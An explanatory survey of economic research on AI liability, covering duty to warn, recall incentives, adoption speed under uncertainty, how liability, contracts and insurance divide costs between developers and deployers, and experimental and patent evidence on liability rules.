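A post-sale duty to warn does better in the model. The firm is liable only if it failed to give a warning that was worth its cost. In the example, staying silent would cost the firm $60 per customer in damages and warning costs $6, so it warns. Customers who have been warned bear the cost of their own injuries, so the half who should stop using the product do, and the rest continue. Society gains $10 per customer, less the $6 cost of the warning.

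The American Law Institute set out a duty of this kind in section 10 of its 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law. More than 30 states have adopted some version of it, according to Spier. It applies if a reasonable seller would give a warning, which requires four things:

- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, of a substantial risk to people or property.
- The seller can identify the people who need the warning and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk.
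- The warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning.

A company that hosts a model would usually meet the middle two conditions easily, since it has its customers' accounts and can put a notice on their screens. A developer that has published a model's weights may not know who is running them.

The duty to warn improves the total by moving costs onto customers. In the example, customers lose nothing under strict liability. Under the duty to warn, half of them give up a product worth $40 to them on average, and the other half keep using it and bear $60 each in expected harm, so the average loss is $50. In Spier's model, buyers anticipate this loss and pay less for the product, but a user of a free chatbot can't get a discount. The model also leaves out harm to third parties, which a user who has read the warning can ignore at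 no personal cost unless the law makes the user pay.

Courts would find the rule hard to apply well. To decide whether a warning was worth its cost, a court would have to know how dangerous the product was, how much customers valued it and what contacting them would have cost. Spier calls these "heroic assumptions". Under strict liability, a court only has to observe the injuries. A compromise would be to keep strict liability but excuse any firm that has warned its customers. Spier notes that firms would then warn too often. In the example, if the average harm were only $10, no customer should stop using the product, yet the firm would spend $6 on a warning to escape $10 of liability.

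Being able to act after a sale also weakens a firm's incentive to design a safe product. Spier finds that firms invest most in safety when they have no liability, less under strict liability and least under the duty to warn. Buyers pay a larger premium for a safer design when they know nobody will warn them than when they expect a warning. Overall welfare is highest under the duty to warn and lowest with no liability, so the lower investment is efficient as long as buyers can see how much the firm has spent on safety.

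Buyers of AI systems mostly can't see this, and when they can't, the duty to warn gives the firm at best a weak reason to design safely. In the example, the flaw costs society $56 per customer even after a warning. The firm pays $6 of this under the duty to warn, whereas under strict liability it would pay $60. Spier suggests adding compulsory testing, or negligence liability for careless design, if firms are investing too little. For AI, the duty to warn therefore seems better as a supplement to liability for the original flaw than as a replacement for it.

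All this assumes that customers respond to recalls. Spier cites an estimate that one-third of recalled vehicles are never repaired. If fixes for an open-weight model reached only two-thirds of the harmful use, the early test in the worked example would be worth paying for. Spier credits Hua with modelling, in 2009, how far the law should oblige customers to return a product, an obligation that affects the maker's incentive to fix it. Chen and Hua's 2012 study of remedies after sale belongs to the same line of work.

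### When a recall invites lawsuits

In Spier's model, a manufacturer can recall a product without attracting claims for past injuries. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, dropped that assumption. Victims often can't tell whether a product caused their injury, so many never sue. A recall looks like an admission of fault and prompts claims from people who would not otherwise have sued, including some whose injuries had another cause. Ben-Shahar reports in the draft that nobody had sued over the cholesterol drug Baycol before its maker withdrew it, and that close to 15,000 lawsuits followed within a year. The withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 led to a similar rush of lawsuits.

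An example shows how this delays recalls. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 40% chance that its product is harmful, and the truth will come out in a year anyway. Another year of sales is worth $10 million. If the product is harmful, that year will do $40 million of harm, and past users already have $50 million of claims. The expected harm from continuing is 0.4 × $40 million = $16 million, which is more than the sales are worth, so the firm should recall the product now.

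If the firm waits, it earns $10 million and expects to pay $16 million for new harm and 0.4 × 50 = $20 million for old harm, a net loss of $26 million. If a recall had no effect on the old claims, recalling would cost $20 million and the firm would do it. But if the recall leads courts to award the whole $50 million, whether or not the product was to blame, recalling costs $24 million more than waiting. A firm therefore has more reason to wait when its product has more past users.

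The same fear discourages research after release, because a firm that wouldn't act on bad news has little reason to pay to look for it. This adds to the reluctance to test before release that Ramakrishnan describes.

Ben-Shahar proposes reducing the liability that a recall brings, for instance by keeping the recall out of evidence. To get the reduction exactly right, courts would need to know things they usually can't verify. The reduction would also leave some past victims with less compensation. In the example, the reform would aim to cut the firm's expected liability for past harm after a recall from $50 million to $20 million, even though past users have $50 million of valid claims if the product really was harmful.

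Providers of hosted models can also repair the flaw without telling anyone, which stops further harm without appearing to admit fault. Fear of lawsuits may therefore delay AI repairs less than it delays drug recalls, but it gives developers a reason not to disclose them. Past victims then never learn that they had a claim, and deployers don't learn that they should check old decisions.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

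Economists have also looked beyond flaws in single products and asked whether society should adopt AI as a whole slowly while its dangers are unclear. The answer depends largely on whether people can learn about the dangers by waiting or only by using AI.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society can learn whether a technology is dangerous just by waiting. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that such uses exist. If that probability starts at 20% and a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average if they do exist, 20 years without one lower it to about 8%. Society should therefore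 adopt the technology slowly, starting with the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and speed up later.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best path to full adoption of a new technology takes about 40 years if there is a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back, annual damage is one to five times the sector's output, and the technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one. If it grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Damage in the model rises with the technology's abilities, so a faster-growing technology does more damage if society is stuck with it. This result holds only when potential damage is large. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the inputs as an illustration and warn that the true values are very uncertain.

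In this model, firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too fast and may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so platforms could be among the first adopters when they should be among the last. A tax on use equal to the expected damage that each firm doesn't pay for would correct both problems, but it would have to differ by sector. A simpler rule bans the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it has a better record. Guerreiro and colleagues, in a 2026 revision of their paper, add that taxes on harm are not enough because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't observe what each one believes. They propose that the regulator decide whether a trial is required before release.

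Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harm is discovered only through use. In the two-period model, full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period, and damage *d*, larger than *b*, if AI is harmful. AI is harmful with probability μ, and society values the second period at a fraction δ of the first. The chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of possible adoption that takes place, so full adoption always reveals it.

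Let *b* = 1, *d* = 3, δ = 0.9 and μ = 0.4. Full adoption has an expected value in the first period of

*b* − μ*d* = 1 − 1.2 = −0.2

The first period has an expected value of −0.2, so society shouldn't adopt AI on that basis alone. But by the second period, society knows whether AI is harmful. It continues using AI if it is harmless, which has probability 0.6, and stops otherwise. The second period is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.54, which brings the total to 0.34. Society accepts an expected loss at first because it can stop if AI proves harmful.

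In general, full adoption is worthwhile if *b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b* is above zero, which rearranges to

μ < (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*)

With these numbers, the threshold is about 49%. The 2024 draft of Gans's paper has *d* − δ*b* in the denominator, which would put the threshold at about 90%. That can't be right, because the draft's own formula for the total value gives −0.44 at a probability of 60%.

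If society can't undo adoption, the early loss repeats in the second period and the total is −0.2 × 1.9 = −0.38. Adopting on a smaller scale reduces the loss, but even the best partial adoption, about 36%, has a value of −0.09. If the probability of harm is slightly lower, at 35%, adopting about 46% is worth +0.09, even though society would adopt nothing if it couldn't learn. So learning through use can still justify a limited start when adoption is permanent.

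The disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is mostly about facts. With the original numbers, waiting one period while laboratories look for the harm beats immediate reversible adoption if they would find an existing harm more than about 72% of the time. A test for dangerous chemistry advice might reach that level, but laboratories probably can't study the effect of chatbots on schools that way. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the paper, lists education, misinformation and jobs as areas where evidence requires real deployment. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that society might learn something from early adoption.

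Gans's assumption that learning rises in proportion to use probably overstates the case for a full release. If a provider gave a new model 1% of 100 million daily conversations, a failure that happens once in a million conversations would occur about once a day. It would almost certainly occur within a week, though someone would still have to notice it. In a 2024 commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans also favoured small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. Small releases are less likely to reveal harms that appear only when nearly everyone uses a system, such as changes in what employers expect.

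Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning and assume that a technology can't be scaled back. They recommend a limit on how far a firm may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The firm can expand more slowly if it privately learns something worrying. Of the policies they consider, this limit gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly what it wants. The regulator still has to judge the right limit from its own evidence.

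Most decisions about AI fall between fully reversible and permanent. A provider can withdraw a hosted model, but doing so disrupts deployers who have rebuilt their work around it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study this middle case, in which regulators learn about harm only after an activity has started and undoing it is costly. They identify conditions under which a regulator should promise in advance not to reopen its decision.

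In Gans's model, a single planner adds up everyone's gains and losses, and the model doesn't specify who compensates the people harmed while society learns. In the reversible example, if AI is harmful, the first period brings a benefit of 1 to some people and damage of 3 to others, so the second group bears the harm of a lesson that benefits everyone. Leaving out compensation also hides an incentive problem. A developer that collected the whole benefit and paid less than 83% of the damage would release the system even in the permanent case, where society's expected loss is 0.38.

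### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

Someone has to keep looking for harm once a system is on the market, and Figueroa and colleagues argue that the job should go to whoever can do it at the lowest cost. They suggest that regulators should monitor aircraft, where methods of assessing harm are well established and engineers are scarce, and that firms should monitor digital platforms, which outsiders find hard to assess. Large AI models look more like platforms in this respect, but firms need an incentive to look for harm and to act on what they find.

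*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) compares three forms of regulation: liability for harm, orders to withdraw a product, and a requirement for approval before release. A firm first pays for tests and then either gives up or releases the product. Evidence continues to arrive after release at no direct cost, but a bad product harms people in the meantime. Society does best with three cut-offs for the probability that the product is good: the firm abandons testing at the lowest, withdraws the product at the middle one, and releases it at the highest. Without regulation, the firm in this model releases at once and never withdraws.

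If a firm collects all the benefits of a good product, making it pay for all the harm leads it to choose the right cut-offs. If other people benefit too, the firm withdraws the product too soon. Suppose a good product brings society $10 million a month, of which the firm earns $6 million. A bad one still earns the firm $6 million a month but costs other people $21 million, a net loss to society of $15 million. Leaving aside the value of learning from further use, society should withdraw the product once the chance that it is good falls below 60%. A firm that pays the full $21 million gains $6 million if the product is good and loses $15 million if it is bad, so it withdraws the product once that chance falls below 71%.

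Cutting the payment to $15 million a month corrects this. The firm then gains $6 million or loses $9 million, the same ratio as for society, and it withdraws at 60%. But its gains and losses are now only 60% of society's, and it still pays the whole cost of testing, so it gives up on promising products too soon and releases others too early. The best payment is therefore less than full compensation, and its exact level depends on how promising the product looks at first. A lower payment encourages the firm to keep testing an unpromising product, while a higher payment discourages it from releasing a promising one hastily.

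An order to withdraw can take a product off the market at the same point as liability would, but it lets the firm keep everything it earned before the order. Release is therefore worth more to the firm, so it tests for longer before giving up on the product. When testing is cheap, the firm also releases sooner than it would under liability.

A regulator that controls both approval and withdrawal still doesn't control how long the firm tests. A firm that captures most of the benefit and pays for none of the harm will test too much, continuing with a doubtful product in the hope of approval. Henry and colleagues find that the regulator should then set the ideal standards for approval and withdrawal, and use liability to discourage the excess testing. If other people receive a large part of the benefit, the firm tests too little. In that case the best policy is to impose no liability and make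 both standards more lenient.

Henry and colleagues use this to explain why liability matters more for ordinary products and aircraft than for medicines. Vaccines protect even people who never took them, and during the Covid-19 pandemic several governments agreed to shield manufacturers from liability. Some AI systems are probably more like medicines, and others more like ordinary products. A model that helps discover medicines benefits many people who never pay its developer, while most of the value of a customer-service agent goes to the company selling it and the company using it.

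Two assumptions make the results less reliable for AI. The first is that test results are public, whereas AI developers keep most of theirs private. A developer could therefore respond to an approval requirement by showing the regulator only its better results. The second is that bad news doesn't change the firm's earnings, which ignores customers who would leave on their own. Dropping liability can also be the best way to encourage testing, but people injured by a bad product then bear the loss unless a public fund or another source compensates them.

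## How developers and deployers divide the cost through liability, contracts and insurance

In most of the models so far, one firm makes, sells and repairs the product. With AI, either the developer or the deployer could often prevent an accident. For example, a hospital can check an AI's diagnosis before acting on it, and the developer can make wrong diagnoses rarer. The law determines which of them owes the victim money, but contracts and insurance can then move the cost to somebody else.

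### Checking the output or improving the model

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, compare what happens when the developer or the deployer pays for harm caused by a hallucination, a plausible but false answer. The deployer in their model is an expert, such as a surgeon, who chooses between a safe option and a risky one:

1. The developer privately decides how much to spend on accuracy, and sets a price.
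2. The surgeon decides whether to buy the system, knowing how good the technology generally is but not what this developer spent.
3. The system recommends operating or advises against it. Reliable advice is always right, and a hallucination is no better than a coin toss.
4. The surgeon can pay to check a recommendation, which exposes some hallucinations, and then decides.

In one of their illustrations, operating is worth $4,000 to the surgeon but has a 30% chance of causing $20,000 of harm to the patient and $4,000 of damage to the surgeon's reputation. A check costs $200 and catches 80% of hallucinations.

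Suppose the system is reliable 80% of the time and recommends operating. About 4.5% of such recommendations are wrong. A surgeon who is liable for the harm expects to gain $2,909 by operating without checking the recommendation and $3,097 by checking it first, so the surgeon checks. If the developer is liable, the surgeon risks only their reputation and expects to gain $3,818 without checking and $3,279 with a check, so the surgeon doesn't check.

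Making the surgeon liable leads to the right amount of checking, because the surgeon bears the full cost of any harm. But it gives the developer no reason to improve the system, because surgeons can't see how accurate it is and so won't pay more for extra accuracy. If the developer is liable and nobody checks, each additional percentage point of reliability saves the developer $30 in expected damages per decision.

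The table shows the average net gain per decision, after harm and all spending.

| Reliability before the developer spends anything | Surgeon liable | Developer liable |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stays at 50%, surgeon checks, gain of $1,120 | Rises to 63%, no checks, gain of $987 |
| 80% | Stays at 80%, surgeon checks, gain of $2,044 | Rises to 89%, no checks, gain of $2,189 |
| 90% | Stays at 90%, no checks, gain of $2,360 | Rises to 98%, no checks, gain of $2,601 |

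Developer liability becomes the better rule once a system's starting reliability reaches about 65%. Surgeons would still check the system at that point if they were liable, but the accuracy gained by making the developer liable is worth more than the checks lost. A law that works well for today's systems may therefore work badly for later ones.

Better checking by experts can also make the system less accurate. Some experts check its output even when the developer is liable, because they care about their reputations. If they catch 80% of hallucinations, each added percentage point of reliability saves the developer only $6, so the developer spends less on accuracy.

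One compromise is to make the developer pay only if the expert checked. Experts then check too often, partly to shift liability, and courts need proof of what they did. Once the system is good enough that experts stop checking, the developer escapes liability and has no reason to improve it further. Dividing the damages between the developer and the expert weakens each one's incentive.

If buyers could see how accurate a system was, the developer could charge for accuracy, and making the expert liable would produce the right checks and investment. Published independent tests could therefore partly replace developer liability for common errors. They would help much less with rare flaws, which they would probably miss. The analysis also assumes that whoever is liable pays in full.

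### One model behind many products

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a developer that supplies one model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The deployers bear the cost of accidents, mainly through damaged reputations and penalties. The developer bears none of it directly but can charge more for access to a safer model.

The developer spends money on safety, then negotiates a fee with each deployer. The deployers add their own safety work and compete for customers. Each fee covers the cost of running the model and gives the developer a share of what the deployer gains from using it.

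Suppose an improvement costs the developer $6 million and saves each of ten deployers $1 million. If the developer captures half of the savings, its fees rise by only $5 million, so it doesn't make the improvement. The deployers would be willing to pay the $6 million between them, but each negotiates separately, after the developer has decided what to spend.

The shortfall can be large. If the benefit of safety spending grows with its square root, a developer that captures half of that benefit spends about a quarter of what would be best for the industry.

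When a developer does less safety work, deployers often do more. In Tsoy's model, as long as deployers do some safety work themselves, they fully offset a small reduction by the developer, so the finished products are equally safe. This is wasteful because each deployer pays separately for work the developer could have done once. The products do end up less safe if the best amount of developer spending would have made them safer than deployers aim for.

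Competition generally leads deployers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers a deployer's costs and helps it take customers from its rivals.

In this model, safety and profits don't change if the law moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer, because the developer raises its fees to cover the damages it now expects to pay. Liability for harm that nobody paid for before leads to more safety work if the accidents are preventable. If most of them aren't, it mainly reduces profits and the money available for safety.

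De Chiara and colleagues find that who is liable matters a great deal, while Tsoy finds that it may make no difference. The findings differ mainly because Tsoy assumes that deployers know how much the developer has spent on safety when they negotiate. That is plausible for common errors, which a deployer can measure in a trial, but not for a failure that occurs once in a million conversations. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only errors that become steadily rarer with more safety training. Fees reflect only the costs that deployers bear, so they give the developer no reason to prevent harm that victims never trace to the system.

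Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak minimum safety standard for deployers alone can make products less safe.

In a simple version of the model, a developer and a deployer split the revenue equally, and safer products earn more. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. If the law requires the deployer's finished product to reach 0.4, the developer can stop contributing, because the deployer must then provide all the safety itself or leave the market. The product's safety falls by a fifth, to 0.4. The developer loses a fifth of its revenue but spends nothing on safety, so its profit rises slightly, while the deployer's falls by almost 80%.

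Stronger rules for both companies avoid this. If the law requires a safety level of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and both profits rise by a third. Each company benefits from the other's safety work, but without the law neither can count on the other to do its part.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring. One likely reason is that the companies in Laufer and colleagues' model agree on their shares before doing any work, so the developer keeps its half of the revenue even if it leaves all the safety work to the deployer. In Tsoy's model, a developer that has done little gets a lower fee. A rule that applies only to deployers is therefore riskier where long-term contracts fix the developer's share in advance.

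### What developers promise in their contracts

Contracts can relieve developers of much of the liability the law assigns them. The table compares the May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard business agreement with its *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

| | Business customers | Individual users |
|---|---|---|
| The most OpenAI will pay | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months | What the user paid in the previous 12 months, or $100 if that is more |
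| Promise of quality | The service will broadly match its documentation | None |
| Indirect losses, such as lost profits | Excluded, with exceptions | Excluded |
| Claims by outsiders | OpenAI covers intellectual property claims, and the customer covers claims about its own applications | Organisations cover claims arising from their use |
| Disputes | Arbitration | Arbitration, with no class actions |

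For business customers, the cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes the same exceptions from OpenAI's business terms of January 2026.

A cap like this can leave a developer with a reason to fix known flaws but not to look for new ones. Suppose the $50 million flaw from the worked example costs 50 deployers $1 million each, and each pays the developer $100,000 a year. The developer owes them at most $5 million, or 10% of the harm. In the original version of that example, a 10% share is enough to make the developer fix a known flaw, but it would have to bear 46% before it would pay for the test.

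The real share may be even lower, because the exclusion of lost profits covers much of what a business could lose. The law firm Clyde & Co's article *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a retailer that loses millions in sales because its AI system underestimates Christmas demand. Under terms like OpenAI's, the retailer would probably recover little or nothing unless it could prove gross negligence.

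The cap also doesn't apply to promises to cover outsiders' claims, which favors OpenAI. If a deployer's chatbot injures someone who sues OpenAI, the deployer may have to cover the entire claim. But if the victim sues the deployer, the deployer can normally recover no more than a year's fees from OpenAI, even when the flaw was in the model.

An individual who pays $20 a month can recover at most $240, where the law allows such a limit. For losses of a few dollars each, the ban on class actions matters more than the limit because it stops victims from combining their claims. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, and they can still use small claims courts.

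Other developers set similar limits. Cohere caps each side's liability at 12 months' fees, and DeepSeek excludes indirect losses even when a claim rests on negligence or product liability, according to clauses ConductAtlas quotes. The contract-data company TermScout found in 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability. Only 33% offered to cover intellectual property claims, and 17% of contracts included a promise that the product would match its documentation.

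OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, extend the company's promise to cover intellectual property claims to include claims about a model's output. The promise excludes test versions of products, and it doesn't apply if the customer ignored OpenAI's filters or safety features or modified the output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that a similar promise by Microsoft encourages customers to use the product and gives Microsoft a reason to prevent infringement. By the same reasoning, a promise to cover physical injury or lost data would give a developer a reason to prevent them, but OpenAI's terms contain no such general promise.

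OpenAI's terms also make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including purchases. This resembles the rule that makes the surgeon liable. That rule works well when the user can check the output before it does harm, but an agent may finish a task before its user sees what it did. For example, the person whose AI agent allegedly took someone else's place in a fitness class had little chance to prevent it.

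The person who lost the place never agreed to any AI company's terms, so those terms can't limit that person's claim. Clyde & Co give the example of a patient harmed because a doctor relied on an AI diagnosis. The patient is outside the chain of contracts and would normally have to prove negligence, because English law probably doesn't treat stand-alone software as a product.

Contracts affect whether the developer or the hospital ends up paying when an AI system harms a patient. If the patient sues the developer and wins, the developer may be able to recover the money from the hospital under their contract. It can recover only what the hospital is able to pay, so a developer that supplies many small deployers keeps more of the risk than its contracts assign to it.

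### What insurance covers

A deployer left with the cost can insure against it, but may not know whether its policy covers AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies. Insurers call this silent coverage because the policies don't explicitly address the risk and insurers haven't priced it. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI, while others have started to cover it explicitly, but on inconsistent terms.

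Insurers may also be charging too little. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so they only suggest that insurers are underpricing the risk.

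The bigger difficulty is that one flaw can affect many of an insurer's customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays out about $10 million every year. If the deployers all use the same model and would all lose money from the same flaw, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but a $1 billion payout might bankrupt the insurer.

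Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. They advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at the model's developer until the industry can estimate those losses better. A deployer with this exclusion in its policy would bear most of the cost of a flaw in the model, because its contract with the developer caps what it can recover.

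Clyde & Co add that insurers may dispute whether claims from one flaw count as one event. If a policy pays up to $5 million per event, with no other limit, a deployer with ten losses of $2 million would recover $20 million if they count as separate events but $5 million if they count as one.

### When insurance makes developers safer

Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can charge riskier companies more, make them pay part of each loss, inspect their safety practices and refuse to cover those that fall short.

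Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that injure outsiders, because customers don't demand a discount for those risks and a judgment-proof developer could never pay for all the damage. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of damage. An insurer could cover the whole amount and charge exactly the expected loss.

| Safety programme | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost without insurance | Insurance premium | Total cost with full insurance |
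|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2 billion | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

A fully insured developer chooses the comprehensive programme, which is also best for society. But it wouldn't buy full insurance voluntarily, because running the basic programme uninsured costs it much less. Trout therefore favours a legal requirement to insure against catastrophes.

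The terms of the insurance matter as much as having it. If the developer insures only its own $5 billion, a better programme lowers the premium by less than the programme costs, so the developer keeps the basic one. If the insurer covers everything but can't tell the programmes apart, it must charge the same premium for all of them. The developer then has no financial reason to run any programme, and the insurance spreads the losses without reducing them.

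No insurer is likely to offer $200 billion of cover. Trout and colleagues think a company could buy cover worth billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and standards. They suggest government support may be needed beyond that, which would leave taxpayers with part of the cost. A developer that expects a government rescue also has less reason to prevent a catastrophe. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and many contributors to the report work for insurers or related businesses, so they have a commercial interest in this market growing.

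To charge safer developers lower premiums, an insurer has to know how risky each developer is. Insurers usually learn this from past claims, but AI systems change so fast that old claims soon become a poor guide. Trout and colleagues propose using safety tests instead. That should work reasonably well for common failures, but rare ones are as hard for insurers to test for as for developers.

Insurers have an advantage in finding rare flaws because they can compare accidents across thousands of customers. In medicine, the Closed Claims Project pooled malpractice claims and used them to improve practice. Trout and colleagues credit it with helping to sharply reduce deaths.

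This works only if companies investigate accidents and share what they find. Trout notes critics' evidence that insurers have sometimes encouraged customers to avoid liability by hiding information or taking safety measures only for show. An insurer that would have to pay a claim benefits if the victim can't prove what went wrong. Lawyers have a similar reason to advise a company to put as little as possible in writing, or to investigate through its legal team, whose work courts often keep confidential. This advice may save the company money, but it can keep other deployers of the same model from learning about the flaw.

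Trout and colleagues propose that insurers require a structured report on the causes of an accident before they settle a major claim, and that they build a shared database of incidents. The reports would do little to prevent further harm if insurers did not share them, and companies will be reluctant to write them if victims' lawyers can use them in court.

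## What experiments and product data show about liability

The economic models assume that companies take more care when carelessness costs them more. This is hard to check because outsiders rarely see what a company spends on safety. Researchers have instead run laboratory experiments in which volunteers could pay to prevent accidents. They have also studied how patents, new products and recalls changed when companies faced more or less liability.

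### Paying to prevent accidents in the laboratory

Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, recruited 192 students in Jena, Germany, and 180 of them reached the main task. Each played two sets of five rounds and started each set with 40 tokens. Each round carried a 5% chance of an accident that would take all of another student's money. Spending one token, worth about 17 euro cents, cut the chance to 1%.

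The victim stood to lose 30 tokens in half of the sessions and 50 in the rest, so a token spent on prevention reduced expected harm by at least 1.2 tokens. In theory, a selfish player would never spend on prevention without liability and would always do so under either liability rule.

| Rule | Predicted share of decisions to prevent | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 50% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 66% |
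| Negligence | 100% | 70% |

Liability increased care by much less than predicted, partly because many students protected strangers even without it. The small difference between strict liability and negligence could have been due to chance. Without liability, students who described themselves as selfish spent less on prevention, and liability seems to have changed mainly their behaviour.

When the victim stood to lose 50 tokens, no injurer could pay in full, but this shortfall made no detectable difference. The result offers limited reassurance about judgment-proof companies, because injurers always had at least 35 tokens and so still bore at least 70% of the harm. Spending a token on prevention was worthwhile for anyone who stood to lose 25 or more. By contrast, the developer in Ramakrishnan's catastrophe example would bear only 2.5% of the harm.

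Kornhauser and Schotter (1990), in *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents*, found a difference between negligence and strict liability. Their participants could choose from many levels of care, and an accident cost the injurer money but harmed no other participant. According to Angelova and colleagues, participants under negligence consistently met a sensible legal standard over 35 rounds, while those under strict liability spent too much on care at first and too little towards the end.

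One plausible reason is that a legal standard specifies how much care to take, while people under strict liability have to work it out themselves. In Jena there was only one precaution to choose, so there was little to work out. AI developers have no settled standard for how much testing is enough, so negligence may guide them less well than it guided these participants.

Who receives the money may also matter. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) reports an experiment with 308 participants in Bonn. An injurer could spend up to 240 points to reduce the chance of an accident from 100% to 20%, and an accident cost the victim 300 points. The injurer then paid either nothing, 270 points to the victim, or a fine of 270 points that went to charity.

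An injurer who cared only about money would spend 45 points on prevention under either the fine or the damages. Injurers actually spent about 25% more on average when the payment went to the victim than when it was a fine. The models in earlier sections treat the two payments as equivalent because the injurer pays the same share of the harm either way. If managers react as these injurers did, compensation prevents more harm than an equally large fine. This may not hold in every setting, since Baumann and colleagues cite an experiment on lying in which fines seemed to deter more than compensation did.

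In *Laws and Norms*, Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet let participants take actions that benefited themselves but could cost strangers money. Liability made people more considerate, and strict liability seemed to do so more than negligence. *Law and Norms*, a later version, reports that liability affected behavior even when the penalty was too weak to make the harmful choice unprofitable.

Companies differ from these participants in ways that could matter a lot. A student deciding alone can be kind to a stranger for a few cents. A manager spends other people's money, may never meet a victim, and may lose a promotion by delaying a product. The experiments also gave participants the exact probability of an accident and a precaution that was known to work. In terms of the worked example, they tested whether people would pay for the $3 million fix, but not whether anyone would pay $2 million to find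 out if there is a flaw.

### Limits on damages and medical patents

Many US states have capped damages for pain, suffering and other non-financial losses. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, used these laws to study medical devices between 1985 and 2005, when 25 states introduced or removed caps. They compared patent applications by inventors in each state when it had a cap and when it did not, using the other states to account for national trends.

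When a cap was in place, patenting of medical instruments was about 14% lower, or roughly four fewer patents a year in a typical state. Most of the drop came after five years. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments didn't fall, which makes it less likely that the states with caps were becoming less inventive overall.

People who think liability discourages innovation would expect the opposite. Galasso and Luo attribute the fall to lower demand from doctors, who buy devices that make accidents less likely when they fear lawsuits. They argue that the caps mainly protected doctors, since federal law already shielded many device makers from claims under state law. The fall was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and small in dentistry.

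The doctors in this study are like deployers, so the study is evidence that holding deployers liable can give their suppliers a reason to develop safer products. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, making the surgeon liable gave the developer no such reason, because surgeons couldn't see how accurate the system was. Surgeons can probably judge a monitoring device or a safer surgical tool more easily than an AI model's error rate.

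### Suppliers that stopped selling

Liability had the opposite effect on medical implants. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines what happened after Vitek, the leading US maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Its implants had begun to break up inside patients. With Vitek unable to pay, 1,605 patients and spouses took part in 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied a raw material.

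Each jaw implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned a few thousand dollars from the implants in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million. DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped supplying the makers of permanent implants, so companies that made heart valves and pacemakers lost suppliers because of a defect in another company's jaw implant.

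Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had safety problems of their own. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the other devices, while patents on the raw materials didn't fall. US companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This suggests that the shortage of materials, rather than patients losing confidence in implants, caused much of the decline.

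In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability for implants they had no part in designing or making. Implant patenting began to recover gradually four to five years later.

Galasso and Luo think the same thing could happen in AI, where many small companies depend on a few large suppliers. A developer that earns only small fees from medical uses might forbid them if its deployers could go bankrupt as Vitek did.

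### What the missing patents were worth

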